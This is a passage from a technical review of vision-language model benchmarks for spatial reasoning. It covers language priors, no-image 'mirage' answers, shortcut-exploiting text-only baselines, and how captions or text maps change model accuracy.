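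A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a model's other evidence, such as shadows and hidden edges, identifies the closer object in 80% of photographs, regardless of the objects' heights in the picture, while height alone identifies it in 85%. When the two disagree, height is more likely to be right, so the model does best by always following height. It then scores 85% overall and 0% on photographs where height misleads. If its other evidence were right 90% of the time, the model would do best to ignore height, and would score 90% whether or not height misleads.

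A model that is bad at judging depth in other ways can therefore do best overall by relying on height, even if it then fails the counter questions. The problem in that case is its weak evidence about depth rather than its use of height. Photographs do contain better evidence, since the specialised depth program scored 97.6% on BLINK.

A model clearly misuses a cue when it gives the cue more weight than it deserves. Dan tests for this by comparing the cue's correlation with the model's answers to its correlation with the truth. The two would be equal for a perfect model. On depth, the cue's correlation is 0.71 with the truth and 0.73 to 0.75 with the three models' answers, so the models barely overuse it. On distance between objects, the correlation is 0.60 with the truth and 0.79 with GPT-5.5's answers, so GPT-5.5 clearly overuses the cue.

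How much a model should rely on an object's height in the picture also depends on where the picture comes from. A model trained on photographs taken by people standing up may learn to rely on height, and then be given pictures from a camera on a robot's arm, where height is less reliable.

### Do balanced tests settle the question?

If a cue is right only half the time in a test, a model can't score well by using that cue alone, but other cues may still work. In *Single-Image Depth Perception in the Wild* (2016), Chen, Fu and colleagues asked people which of two points in a photograph was closer. When the points were chosen at random, picking the lower one matched people's answers 85.8% of the time. When both points were at the same height, picking the one nearer the centre matched 71.4% of the time. The researchers found no simple rule that worked once the points were also equally far from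 the centre. They kept about half of the pairs random, because a fully balanced set would no longer represent ordinary scenes.

Dan adds that testers should balance the cue that a competent viewer would use, such as the point where an object meets the ground. Otherwise a model may get credit for understanding the scene when it has only made skilful use of the flat picture.

A gap in accuracy between consistent and counter questions can also come partly from the counter questions being harder for reasons other than the cue, so Dan treats his gaps on photographs as upper limits on the cue's influence. People's accuracy on the same counter photographs would help to separate this difficulty from reliance on the cue, but Dan collected no human answers and *Why Far Looks Up* reports none. Pictures that differ only in layout, like those of the corridor or What'sUp's mug under a table, control for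 difficulty better, though they look much less like ordinary photographs.

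## How many questions can be answered with no picture at all?

The no-image test measures how well a model can answer questions from the words alone, and the results vary greatly between tests. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 48% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of college subjects, without the pictures. On CV-Bench, which asks about the number, position and distance of things in pictures, GPT-4o scored 44.8% without the pictures, compared with 41.8% for random guessing.

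### Language priors in the first VQA dataset

The problem has existed since the task began. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 614,000 questions about photographs from MS COCO. They asked people to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" and that nobody could answer without the picture. Other people then answered the questions with and without the picture.

| | Without the picture | With the picture |
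|---|---|---|
| People, all questions | 40.8% | 83.3% |
| People, yes-or-no questions | 67.6% | 95.8% |
| Best model, all questions | 50.4% | 57.8% |

Without the picture, the model did better than people. It had trained on the dataset's answers, so it could learn which answer usually goes with which wording, while people had only common sense. Adding the picture raised the model's accuracy by seven points, but on questions starting with "How many" it lowered accuracy from 43.8% to 40.3%.

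Some of these regularities are extreme. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that start with "How many". A model that answers "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a" is right 87% of the time. This is partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, and they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless the picture contained one.

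To solve this, "yes" and "no" have to be equally common for each question separately. The answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that start with "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that start with "Is the man standing", so a model could still do well from the first few words if the answers were balanced only across the whole dataset.

Goyal and colleagues therefore built VQA v2 by looking for a second picture for every question. They showed a worker the question, its answer and 24 similar pictures, and asked the worker to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times, so it must get at least one wrong. VSR later applied the same principle to spatial relations with pairs of photographs, and What'sUp did so with sets of four.

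| Trained on / tested on | Question only | Best model with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Old dataset / old dataset | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| Old dataset / new dataset | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| New dataset (same amount) / new dataset | 41.5% | 56.1% |

Both models lost about six or seven points on the new questions, so the one with the picture had also been relying on the wording. Training on balanced pairs helped only the model that received pictures. The balance is incomplete. Workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions (photographs of bananas that aren't yellow are rare), and in about 9% of the pairs the most common answer was the same for both pictures.

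### Descriptions of pictures that are not there

The 2016 models had to pick an answer from a list. A current VLM can reply that the picture is missing, but often doesn't. Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 questions about pictures with no pictures attached, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from X-rays to crowds. They used GPT-5 to classify the responses, counting one as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any uncertainty.

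Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt included a common evaluation instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

Models can invent very specific details when they have no picture. Gemini 3 Pro claimed to read a Texas licence plate and to count exactly 98 people in a crowd. When three models were asked to name the object in an astronomical picture, one said Saturn, another said Mars and the third said the Moon.

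In medicine this could do harm. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, using a prompt that listed an attachment when no image was attached. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. So if a patient's photograph fails to upload, the model may report a melanoma instead of asking for the picture. Models pointed out a missing picture more often in the companies' chat apps than through their programming interfaces, but the difference mostly disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

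*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) later extended the test to pictures that are present but useless. It reports mirage rates of 57% to 75% for 14 VLMs on about 19,000 samples from ten areas of VQA. Its remedy uses a separate CLIP encoder to check whether the picture fits the question, without changing the VLM.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes ten models that were given a blank picture, a picture of the wrong kind, or an incorrect picture of the right kind. They gave unsupported answers in 45% to 88% of these cases. Training them to decline reduced this to between 3% and 18%. After training, none of them gave unsupported answers when the picture was blank, and most of the remaining errors involved incorrect pictures of the right kind. The trained models also declined some questions that came with the correct picture.

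### How much of the score remains?

An invented description can still lead to the right answer. To measure how often it does, Asadi and colleagues define a model's mirage score on a test as

accuracy without the pictures / accuracy with the pictures

The study tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six tests: MMMU-Pro, two tests on videos, and three on medical or microscope images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images or videos. Averages on individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests at the upper end.

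Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and test, accuracy without pictures was larger than the gain from adding them, which is equivalent to a mirage score above 0.5. Their own results include two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro. It got 32% without pictures and 69% with them on MicroVQA, a microscopy test, and 38% and 78% on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test.

A mirage score above 0.5 is also weaker evidence against a model than it seems, because the ratio does not subtract guessing. On a yes-or-no test, such as the version of the radiology test VQA-RAD in this study, a model that is always right with the picture and guesses at random without it gets 0.50 / 1.00 = 0.50. A weaker model that also relies on the picture, but is right only 70% of the time with it, gets 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. The ratio therefore goes up when a model gets worse at using pictures, even if it has no language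 prior. The people in the 2015 study had a ratio of 40.8 / 83.3 = 0.49, although they certainly looked at the photographs when they had them.

Subtracting the chance level c from both accuracies corrects for this:

(accuracy without − c) / (accuracy with − c)

The chance level of MMMU-Pro depends on the version. Asadi and colleagues describe the test as having four options per question, but *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents three versions: one with four options, one that usually has ten, and one in which the question is part of the picture. The official score is the average of the last two. Random guessing gets 24.9% on the first version and 12.8% on the second, so the table gives the corrected ratio for both.

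| Model on MMMU-Pro | Without pictures | With pictures | Mirage score | Corrected, four options | Corrected, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Even after the correction, the models keep between a third and two thirds of their above-chance accuracy without the picture. That is a lot for a test that Yue and colleagues had already filtered to remove questions that can be answered without the picture. They gave the questions to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropped any question that at least three of the models usually got right. One question in the original MMMU asked for the five stages in which a virus infects a bacterium. Llama 3 replied that it couldn't see the figure and picked the option that listed the stages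 in their textbook order. The filter removes questions that the models of 2024 could answer this way, but later models have more knowledge.

The best scores with pictures have also risen. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 89% on MMMU-Pro. That is 41 points higher than GPT-5.1's score without pictures, although GPT-6.2 Astra would probably also do better than GPT-5.1 without pictures.

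### Telling the model to guess

Test makers often look for weak questions by removing the image and asking the model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this version of the no-image test with the other version on three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three when told to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23, higher in five and the same in two.

They infer that the model works in two different ways, and that it uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it acts as if it had a picture. This is possible, but the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, so the two prompts differ in more than one way. Whatever the explanation, a filter that asks models to guess will probably miss some questions that they can answer without the picture.

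Memorization may also help models answer without pictures. Naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when it was given no pictures. Both tests are public, so their questions, or similar ones, could have been in its training data.

A model can also learn the patterns in questions and answers directly. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large chest X-ray question set, without the images. On test questions that were not public, it beat every leading VLM in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than ten points on average. ReXVQA includes questions about location and geometry, so even questions that appear to test spatial reasoning can be answerable from the text alone.

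This result is stronger evidence against the test than against the models. Over three rounds of training, the small model had learned patterns in how ReXVQA's questions were written, which the radiologists had not. The result shows that the answers can be predicted from the text, but not that the VLMs predicted them that way.

### B-Clean, and what three guessers would remove

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to repair existing tests. Each model being compared first takes the test without the pictures. The filter removes every question that at least one model got right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with the pictures.

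With three models, this removed about three quarters of each test. Much of that could be luck. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.75³ = 0.58

| Test | Questions | Removed by B-Clean | Expected from three random guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 75.3% | 58% with four options, 34% with ten |
| MicroVQA (five options) | 1,042 | 77.0% | 49% |
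| MedXpertQA-MM (five options) | 2,000 | 74.3% | 49% |

The filter also removes more questions with each model added to the comparison. Ten models guessing at random would remove 94% of a four-option test, so a removed question may need its picture as much as any other. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are good only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

The models got 67% to 73% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right with the picture. None of them had answered any of these questions correctly without it, so the pictures must have supplied the missing information. On MicroVQA, accuracy fell from above 60% to between 15% and 23% on the remaining questions, about what guessing would give. One would expect this from models that mostly give the same answer with and without the picture, though the filter may also have left behind the questions that are hardest for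 any viewer.

### No-image tests on spatial questions

None of the six tests in *Mirage* is about spatial reasoning in photographs, where general knowledge seems to help less. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 44.8% on CV-Bench without pictures, or 0.05 after the chance correction. The same model got 52.3% on the multiple-choice questions of MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Brown and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so GPT-4o might have done somewhat better if it had always guessed.

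They mainly argue that this kind of check is too lenient. It measures what a model can answer from what it has already learned, but it doesn't detect regularities in the test that another model could pick up. To find those regularities, they split a test's questions into five parts. A text-only model, Qwen2-7B, which never sees the pictures, trains on the questions and answers from four parts and then answers the questions in the fifth. They repeat this until the model has answered every part.

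| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial, videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (spatial, pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (general) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two spatial tests are the easiest to exploit. Most of their questions come from templates, and the rooms and objects they ask about follow strong patterns. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases that include them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2".

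VSI-Bench's questions about object size can often be answered from the object's name alone. The dishwashers in the test average 90 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. A simple program that used little more than the typical size of each kind of object scored 61%, on a scale that gives partial credit for close estimates. GPT-5's near-human score on these questions may therefore depend little on measuring objects in the video.

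MMStar shows why the ordinary no-image test is not enough. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about equally low on MMStar (24.2) and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5). Training then raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

The exact gains are uncertain. On CV-Bench, they varied between about 13 and 18 points depending on the run and on how Brown and colleagues divided the questions. Some of the gain on VSI-Bench could come from having questions about the same room in both the training and test parts, but keeping each room's questions in the same part only lowered the gain from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

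### VSI-Bench with and without the video

Many developers train models on new questions made from the test's templates, which carry the same patterns as the test. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 such questions about other rooms and trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model, on them with the videos. They then tested it on VSI-Bench with and without the videos. They also tested it on VSI-Bench-Debiased, a reduced version for which they had used hand-written rules to remove 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. One rule, for example, dropped questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their kind.

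| LLaVA-Video-7B | VSI-Bench, with video | VSI-Bench, no video | Debiased, with video | Debiased, no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

On the original test, the score rose by 20 points with video and by almost as much without it. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from learning what the answers usually are rather than from better spatial reasoning. On the reduced test, a larger part of the improvement depends on the video.

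Deleting the most predictable questions is bound to lower the score without video, so Brown and colleagues measured the gap between the scores with and without video and compared the result with random deletion. For the trained model, the gap grew from 12.4 points to 16.7, but it stayed at 12.4 when they deleted the same number of questions at random. For Cambrian-S, a video model with spatial training, it grew from 19.2 to 26.0. It hardly changed for models that had already scored low without video.

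The reduced test measures a different mix of abilities from the full test, because the rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The trained model still scores 32 on it without video. A method that uses only text also can't detect layout shortcuts.

### Does a model ignore the picture when it has one?

A model that can answer a question without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. For example, a model that has learned that bananas are yellow will answer "yellow" with no picture. It will give the same answer when shown a photograph of a yellow banana, and we can't tell from the answer alone whether the photograph affected it.

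Comparing accuracy with and without pictures gives only a lower limit on how often the picture matters. GPT-5.1 scored 76% on MMMU-Pro with pictures and 48% without, so pictures turned a wrong answer into a right one for at least 28% of the questions. They may also have contributed to its other right answers, so the share of questions where the picture helped could be anywhere from 28% to 76%.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to narrow this down by looking inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, while they answered questions with the picture present. They call an answer "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the picture, and "non-mirage-like" if the model instead replies that it can't tell. To keep topic and wording from revealing the label, they had another model rephrase each question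 four times and looked for cases where two phrasings of the same question about the same picture got different labels.

They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that work on a model's internal vectors, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Probes on the vectors that pass from layer to layer were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that had only the words of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time. The internal vectors seem to add some information, but the advantage ranged from 1 to 13 points.

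Another kind of probe, which uses the difference between the model's internal vectors with and without the picture, did much better, at 71% to 97%. But the label depends on the model's answer without the picture, and in the non-mirage cases that answer is a refusal. A probe with access to the model's state during the refusal can easily identify these cases, so the high figures are weak evidence about what happens when the picture is there.

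A model is labeled mirage-like even when it uses the photograph to confirm its guess. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only a stand-in, because nobody can directly observe whether an answer came from the picture.

They also suggest that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from the text and doesn't need a picture. In the other, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. Part of the evidence is a measure of how much the question helps:

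log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, this averages 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, reading the question makes the right answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro and about a third less likely on VQA-RAD. Questions that give the answer away therefore can't alone explain the mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the idea that these answers come from an internal false picture as a hypothesis. They did not alter the internal vectors to see whether the answers change, or test spatial questions about photographs.

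Changing the picture is a more direct test than removing it. If the photograph shows a green banana and the model still answers "yellow", it has ignored the photograph, and if it answers "green", it has not. What'sUp changes the picture in this way to test simple spatial relations, so GPT-5 must have used the photographs to reach its near-perfect score.

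## What does a model use when a full description comes with the picture?

When a photograph comes with a full description, VLMs seem to get most of their answers from the description. On the photographs in SpatialEval, the 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, six VLMs averaged 40% with the picture alone and 70% with the picture and a description. Text-only language models given the description scored between 72% and 88%. Wang and colleagues conclude that VLMs rely less on a picture when the text is sufficient. But the answer may simply be easier to find in a good description than in the picture.

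### Maps, mazes, grids and photographs

Three of SpatialEval's four tasks use pictures drawn by a program, and the fourth uses photographs. Every description contains enough information for a person to answer without the picture.

| Task | Picture | Description | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | named shops on a plain map | sentences about pairs of shops, such as which is southeast of which | In which direction is one shop from another? |
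| Mazes | coloured blocks, with the path in blue | the maze drawn in characters, with # for walls | How many right turns does the path make? |
| Grids | 25 squares, each showing an animal | the animals' names, row by row | How many squares contain a rabbit? |
| Photographs | everyday scenes | a caption of over 1,000 words on average | How many cranes are lifting the orange truck bed? |

The *SpatialEval* page on Hugging Face lists 4,635 questions in each input format, apparently 1,500 for each drawn task and 135 for the photographs. Random guessing would score 25% on maps and grids, and 33% on mazes because one of the three questions about each maze is yes-or-no. Several models score almost exactly 33% or 67% on that question, so one answer is probably right two thirds of the time. A model that always gave the more common answer to it and guessed on the other two would score (25 + 25 + 67)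 / 3 = 39% on mazes.

Most open VLMs of 2024 did little better than guessing from the pictures of maps and mazes. The commercial models did better, at least with text:

| Task | GPT-4o, picture | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, both | Claude 3 Opus, picture | Claude 3 Opus, text | Claude 3 Opus, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 61.7% | 61.6% | 64.3% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Mazes | 41.0% | 35.3% | 38.2% | 16.3% | 27.7% | 33.2% |
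| Grids | 83.3% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 45.5% | 95.7% | 88.8% |

GPT-4o is an exception to Wang and colleagues' statement that the commercial models consistently did worse from the picture than from text, which is true of Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o did better from the picture on mazes and equally well on maps. The maze result is weak evidence that it could follow the path, since its score of 41.0% is barely above what always giving the same answer to the yes-or-no question would score. The map result is more convincing. GPT-4V, the earlier OpenAI model, scored 23.7% from the same map pictures, about what guessing gives, so the disadvantage of pictures on this task disappeared between GPT-4V and GPT-4o.

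Grids are easier in text because the description names all 25 animals, so a model doesn't have to recognise any of them. From the picture, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, an open VLM, named the animal in the top left corner correctly 69% of the time and the one next to it 45% of the time. It counted animals correctly 28% of the time, close to guessing.

### Removing and replacing the picture

To find out what the picture adds to a sufficient description, Wang and colleagues kept the text and changed the picture. They removed it, replaced it with random noise, or swapped it for the picture from a different question. These are the results on grids for the five VLMs that they tested in every condition:

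| VLM, always with the description | Matching picture | No picture | Noise | A different grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 73.1% | 61.5% | 41.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 39.0% | 59.1% | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 47.8% | 58.1% | 51.1% | 36.3% |
| Bunny-Phi-2-EVA | 40.1% | 48.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 34.9% | 42.5% | 36.5% | 33.9% |

All five models did better without the picture, and LLaVA-1.6-34B gained 20.1 points. A sixth model, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, lost 4.6 points. Wang and colleagues take the ablations as evidence that VLMs don't rely heavily on the picture when the text is good enough.

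But a model that ignored the picture would get the same score in every column, and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B's score ranges from 41.6% to 73.1% with the same description each time. The picture clearly affected its answers, usually for the worse. Replacing the grid with a different one lowered the scores of three models by 10 to 17 points, presumably because the new picture contradicts the text. Later experiments test such contradictions more directly.

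In the noise column, every model did worse than with no picture, by 11 points on average, even though noise shows no animals and contradicts nothing. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from having any picture in the input, whatever it shows. LLaVA-1.6-34B, which has the largest gain in the study, did even worse with noise than with the matching grid. The wording may also play a part, because the text-only question introduces a grid, while the question with a picture introduces a figure and then says that the same figure can be written as text.

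The maze results add little. Swapping the maze for another one changed the scores of seven VLMs by between −0.2 and +3.7 points, which Wang and colleagues also count as evidence against reliance on the picture. But these models scored between 22% and 39% with the correct maze, about as well as guessing or giving fixed answers, so a wrong picture could not have lowered their scores much.

The harm was also less widespread among the commercial models. When GPT-4o, GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.0 were tested on the three drawn tasks, adding the matching picture to the text raised the score in eight of the twelve combinations of model and task and lowered it in four. The average change was close to zero.

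Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer open model, still did worse when the picture was added to the text. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), it solved 10.2% of grid puzzles step by step from text alone, and 2.8% from the text and picture together. Most of the drop was on the easier puzzles, where the text-based models did best.

### Photographs with thousand-word captions

Wang and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about photographs that already had very long captions. The last column of the table shows how the VLM's language backbone scored with only the caption, before any training on pictures.

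| VLM | Picture only | Picture plus text | Text-only backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 44.5% | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 43.2% | 80.6% | 71.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 36.8% | 76.1% | 80.0% |
| CogVLM | 41.9% | 59.4% | |
| CogAgent | 40.0% | 47.1% | |
| Qwen-VL | 32.9% | 72.9% | |

Adding the caption raised accuracy by 30 points on average, compared with 7 points for adding the description on the drawn tasks. Wang and colleagues write that the disparity is more pronounced on natural images. This is because the captions are so much easier to use than the other descriptions. VLMs do not seem to find photographs especially hard to use, since their picture-only scores average 40% on photographs and about 29% on the drawn tasks. On mazes, adding the text did not help the open VLMs at all, which pulls down the 7-point average.

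LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B is the clearest case. The scores that Wang and colleagues report for photographs are all consistent with a set of 155 questions, rather than the 135 in the public release. If there were 155, the model answered 69 correctly from the photograph and 129 from the photograph and caption together. Its backbone, Vicuna-13B, which had never processed a picture, answered 131 correctly from the caption. These scores suggest, but do not prove, that the photograph added nothing to the caption.

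With the caption, Vicuna-13B got 24 questions wrong. If the VLM had used the caption as well as its backbone did, and answered those 24 from the photograph at its usual rate of 44.5%, it would have got about 11 of them right and scored 91%. It scored 83.2%, so it did not combine the two sources that well. The comparison is rough, because questions that a long caption doesn't settle may also be harder than average to answer from the photograph.

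The table also doesn't include the same VLM with the caption and no photograph, which is the comparison needed to isolate the photograph's effect. The backbone is a poor substitute, since training on pictures changes how a model handles text. On grids, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B scored 58% from the description alone, while its backbone, Vicuna-13B, scored 46%. If training also helped with captions, the photograph may have lowered this VLM's score. The VLM built on the smaller Vicuna-7B scored 9 points higher with the photograph and caption than its backbone did with the caption, and either the photograph or the extra training could be responsible.

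With 155 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points either way, which is small compared with the 30-point gain but large compared with the differences between the VLM and its backbone. Wang and colleagues did not test the models on the questions alone, without photograph or caption, so some of the picture-only accuracy may come from how the questions are worded.

The larger problem is that a 1,000-word caption can already include the spatial relations being tested. The caption for the crane question, for example, mentions a crane holding up the orange truck bed to the right of another crane. A model that reads this hardly needs to reason about space, because the person who wrote the caption has already found the cranes, told them apart and worked out which is on which side. The experiment therefore compares what the VLM extracts from a photograph with what a person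 extracted from it, and the person does much better. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues similarly describe VLMs as translating the picture into language before reasoning, and consider it logical that this automatic translation is worse than a human one.

Relying on the caption is also sensible, because when two sources contain the same answer, a model should use the one it reads much more accurately. The evidence of weakness is the low picture-only scores, which don't depend on whether a model relies on captions when it has them.

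### The same photographs with newer models

Newer models can answer nearly all of these questions from text alone. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) included 135 questions from SpatialEval's photographs in SiT-Bench, a text-only test described in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* GPT-4o answered 91.9% of them correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 96.3%, and Qwen3-VL-32B 98.5%, the same as people.

Scores from the photographs have also improved but remain much lower. Wizwand's *Spatial Reasoning (Single-Image) on SpatialEval Real*, which collects published scores, lists results from February 2026 for nine models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores range from 54% to 69%, compared with 33% to 45% for the VLMs of 2024. Two of the models, InternVL3-8B and SpaceR-7B, also appear in SiT-Bench. Both score 93.3% from text, but on Wizwand's list they score 62.3% and 62.7%. The two sources may have used different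 instructions, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of about 31 points. These are small models, and the strongest ones of 2026 probably do better from the photographs.

### When the text contains the facts but not the answer

The rest of SiT-Bench tests whether text makes spatial reasoning easy or only lets a model look up the answer. It has 3,892 questions in 17 tasks, from driving through a city to handling objects. For many of them, VLMs turned pictures into descriptions of where things are, often with distances and angles. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, then discarded questions if the description stated the answer outright or lacked the information to work it out, and people reviewed the remaining questions.

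On these questions, text is no guarantee of success. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 59.5%, compared with 74.4% for people and 27.3% for guessing. The scores vary enormously between tasks:

| Task, from text alone | Gemini 3 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| SpatialEval's photograph questions | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| How the viewer or an object moved | 92.8% | 83.0% |
| Change of viewpoint | 72.7% | 71.2% |
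| Outdoor navigation | 47.0% | 64.7% |
| Mental rotation | 45.0% | 68.0% |
| Layout of a scene | 44.5% | 80.0% |
| Hands and objects | 27.8% | 71.5% |

SpatialEval's photograph questions are the easiest for the model by a small margin, and even Llama-3.1-8B, a small text-only model, gets 88% of them right. This supports the suspicion that a model can mostly look up the answers in the captions. Models still make many errors when they have to combine several views or rotate something, even though the text already describes what they would otherwise have to see.

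Models trail people by the most on changes of viewpoint when they work from pictures, as on SpatialGen-Bench, but Gemini 3 Flash does as well as people when it works from text. The two tests use different questions, and people do badly on the text version, perhaps because long lists of positions are tiring to read. Still, the results suggest that much of the difficulty with viewpoints lies in getting positions and directions out of the picture, and less in the rotation itself.

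SiT-Bench also gives evidence that training on pictures can improve a model's answers to questions in text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% and the text-only Qwen3-8B 37.9%. Guo and colleagues suggest that millions of pictures gave the VLM a better grasp of spatial words. The great deal of extra text and question-answering practice in VLM training could also explain the difference. The advantage nearly disappears when both models reason before answering (45.7% and 45.0%). *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* found no benefit from visual training when Qwen3-VL-32B solved puzzles from text.

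### MindCube: captions that leave out what matters

MindCube, a test that uses a few photographs of one scene from different sides, produced the opposite result from SpatialEval. In *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced the photographs with captions. They requested both brief captions and detailed ones that concentrate on spatial relations between objects. The VLMs then answered the questions from the captions alone.

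| VLM | Photographs | Detailed captions | Brief captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.1% | 35.9% | 34.2% |
| RoboBrain-8B | 41.8% | 35.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3% | 28.8% | 27.0% |

Random guessing gives about 32% on MindCube. With captions in place of the photographs, the two better models fell almost to that level, so the photographs had provided information that the captions did not. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was already at chance with the photographs, so its score had little room to fall.

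The MindCube and SpatialEval results do not really conflict, because their captions are so different. SpatialEval's are long and written by people. MindCube's come from a one-sentence instruction to describe a single picture, with no mention of the question or the other photographs. A typical question asks what is behind a plant as seen from the second photograph, when the answer is visible only in another photograph. To answer, the model has to recognise the same plant in both, but two separate captions may not describe it in the same words. People have this difficulty too. Five annotators averaged 94.6% on a selection of MindCube's questions with photographs, but people scored only 80% on the scene-layout questions that SiT-Bench adapted from MindCube into text.

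A better text does not always solve the problem. In another experiment, Wang, Yin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B a correct map of the scene in text form instead of the photographs. The map listed where each object and each camera was and which way it faced. The model answered 1,050 questions, either directly or after reasoning in writing:

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Photographs | Correct map as text |
|---|---|---|
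| Direct answer | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning first | 40.5% | 41.4% |

The model scored at chance when it answered directly from the map, even though the map contained the layout it would otherwise have had to infer. With reasoning, its total scores with the map and with the photographs differed by ten questions. It scored higher with the map when the camera had stood among the objects (41.7% against 36.0%), but higher with the photographs when the camera had moved around them (58.0% against 44.4%).

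A model therefore needs to reason well enough to benefit from a description. The two commercial models that improved so much with written three-dimensional data on SpaceCast-Bench apparently did. In *VeriWorld* (2026), by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro found its way through mazes seen in the first person in 10 of 15 runs, both with and without a written log of positions, though 15 runs could easily be too few to show a moderate effect.

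The form of the text matters as well. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) gave several models small mazes in four formats. On average, the models solved 34% from a list of coordinates, 27% from a description in words, 15% from a map drawn in characters and 7% from a picture. Low text-only scores, like those on SpatialEval's character mazes, can therefore come from an awkward description as well as from weak spatial reasoning.

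### Characters and squares in the same kind of picture

In all these experiments, text reaches the backbone as words and the picture reaches it through the vision encoder. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) removes that difference by showing the models both text and shapes as images. Levental drew 15 grids of 15 × 15 cells, each with between 24 and 94 cells filled, and made two images of each grid. One shows a # for every filled cell and a dot for every empty one. The other shows the filled cells as black squares on white. The models had to write out which cells were filled, without using code.

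Levental scores the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of cells marked as filled that really are filled) and recall R (the share of filled cells that the model marked):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model | F1, characters | F1, squares | Cells correct, characters | Cells correct, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 90.6% | 66.9% |
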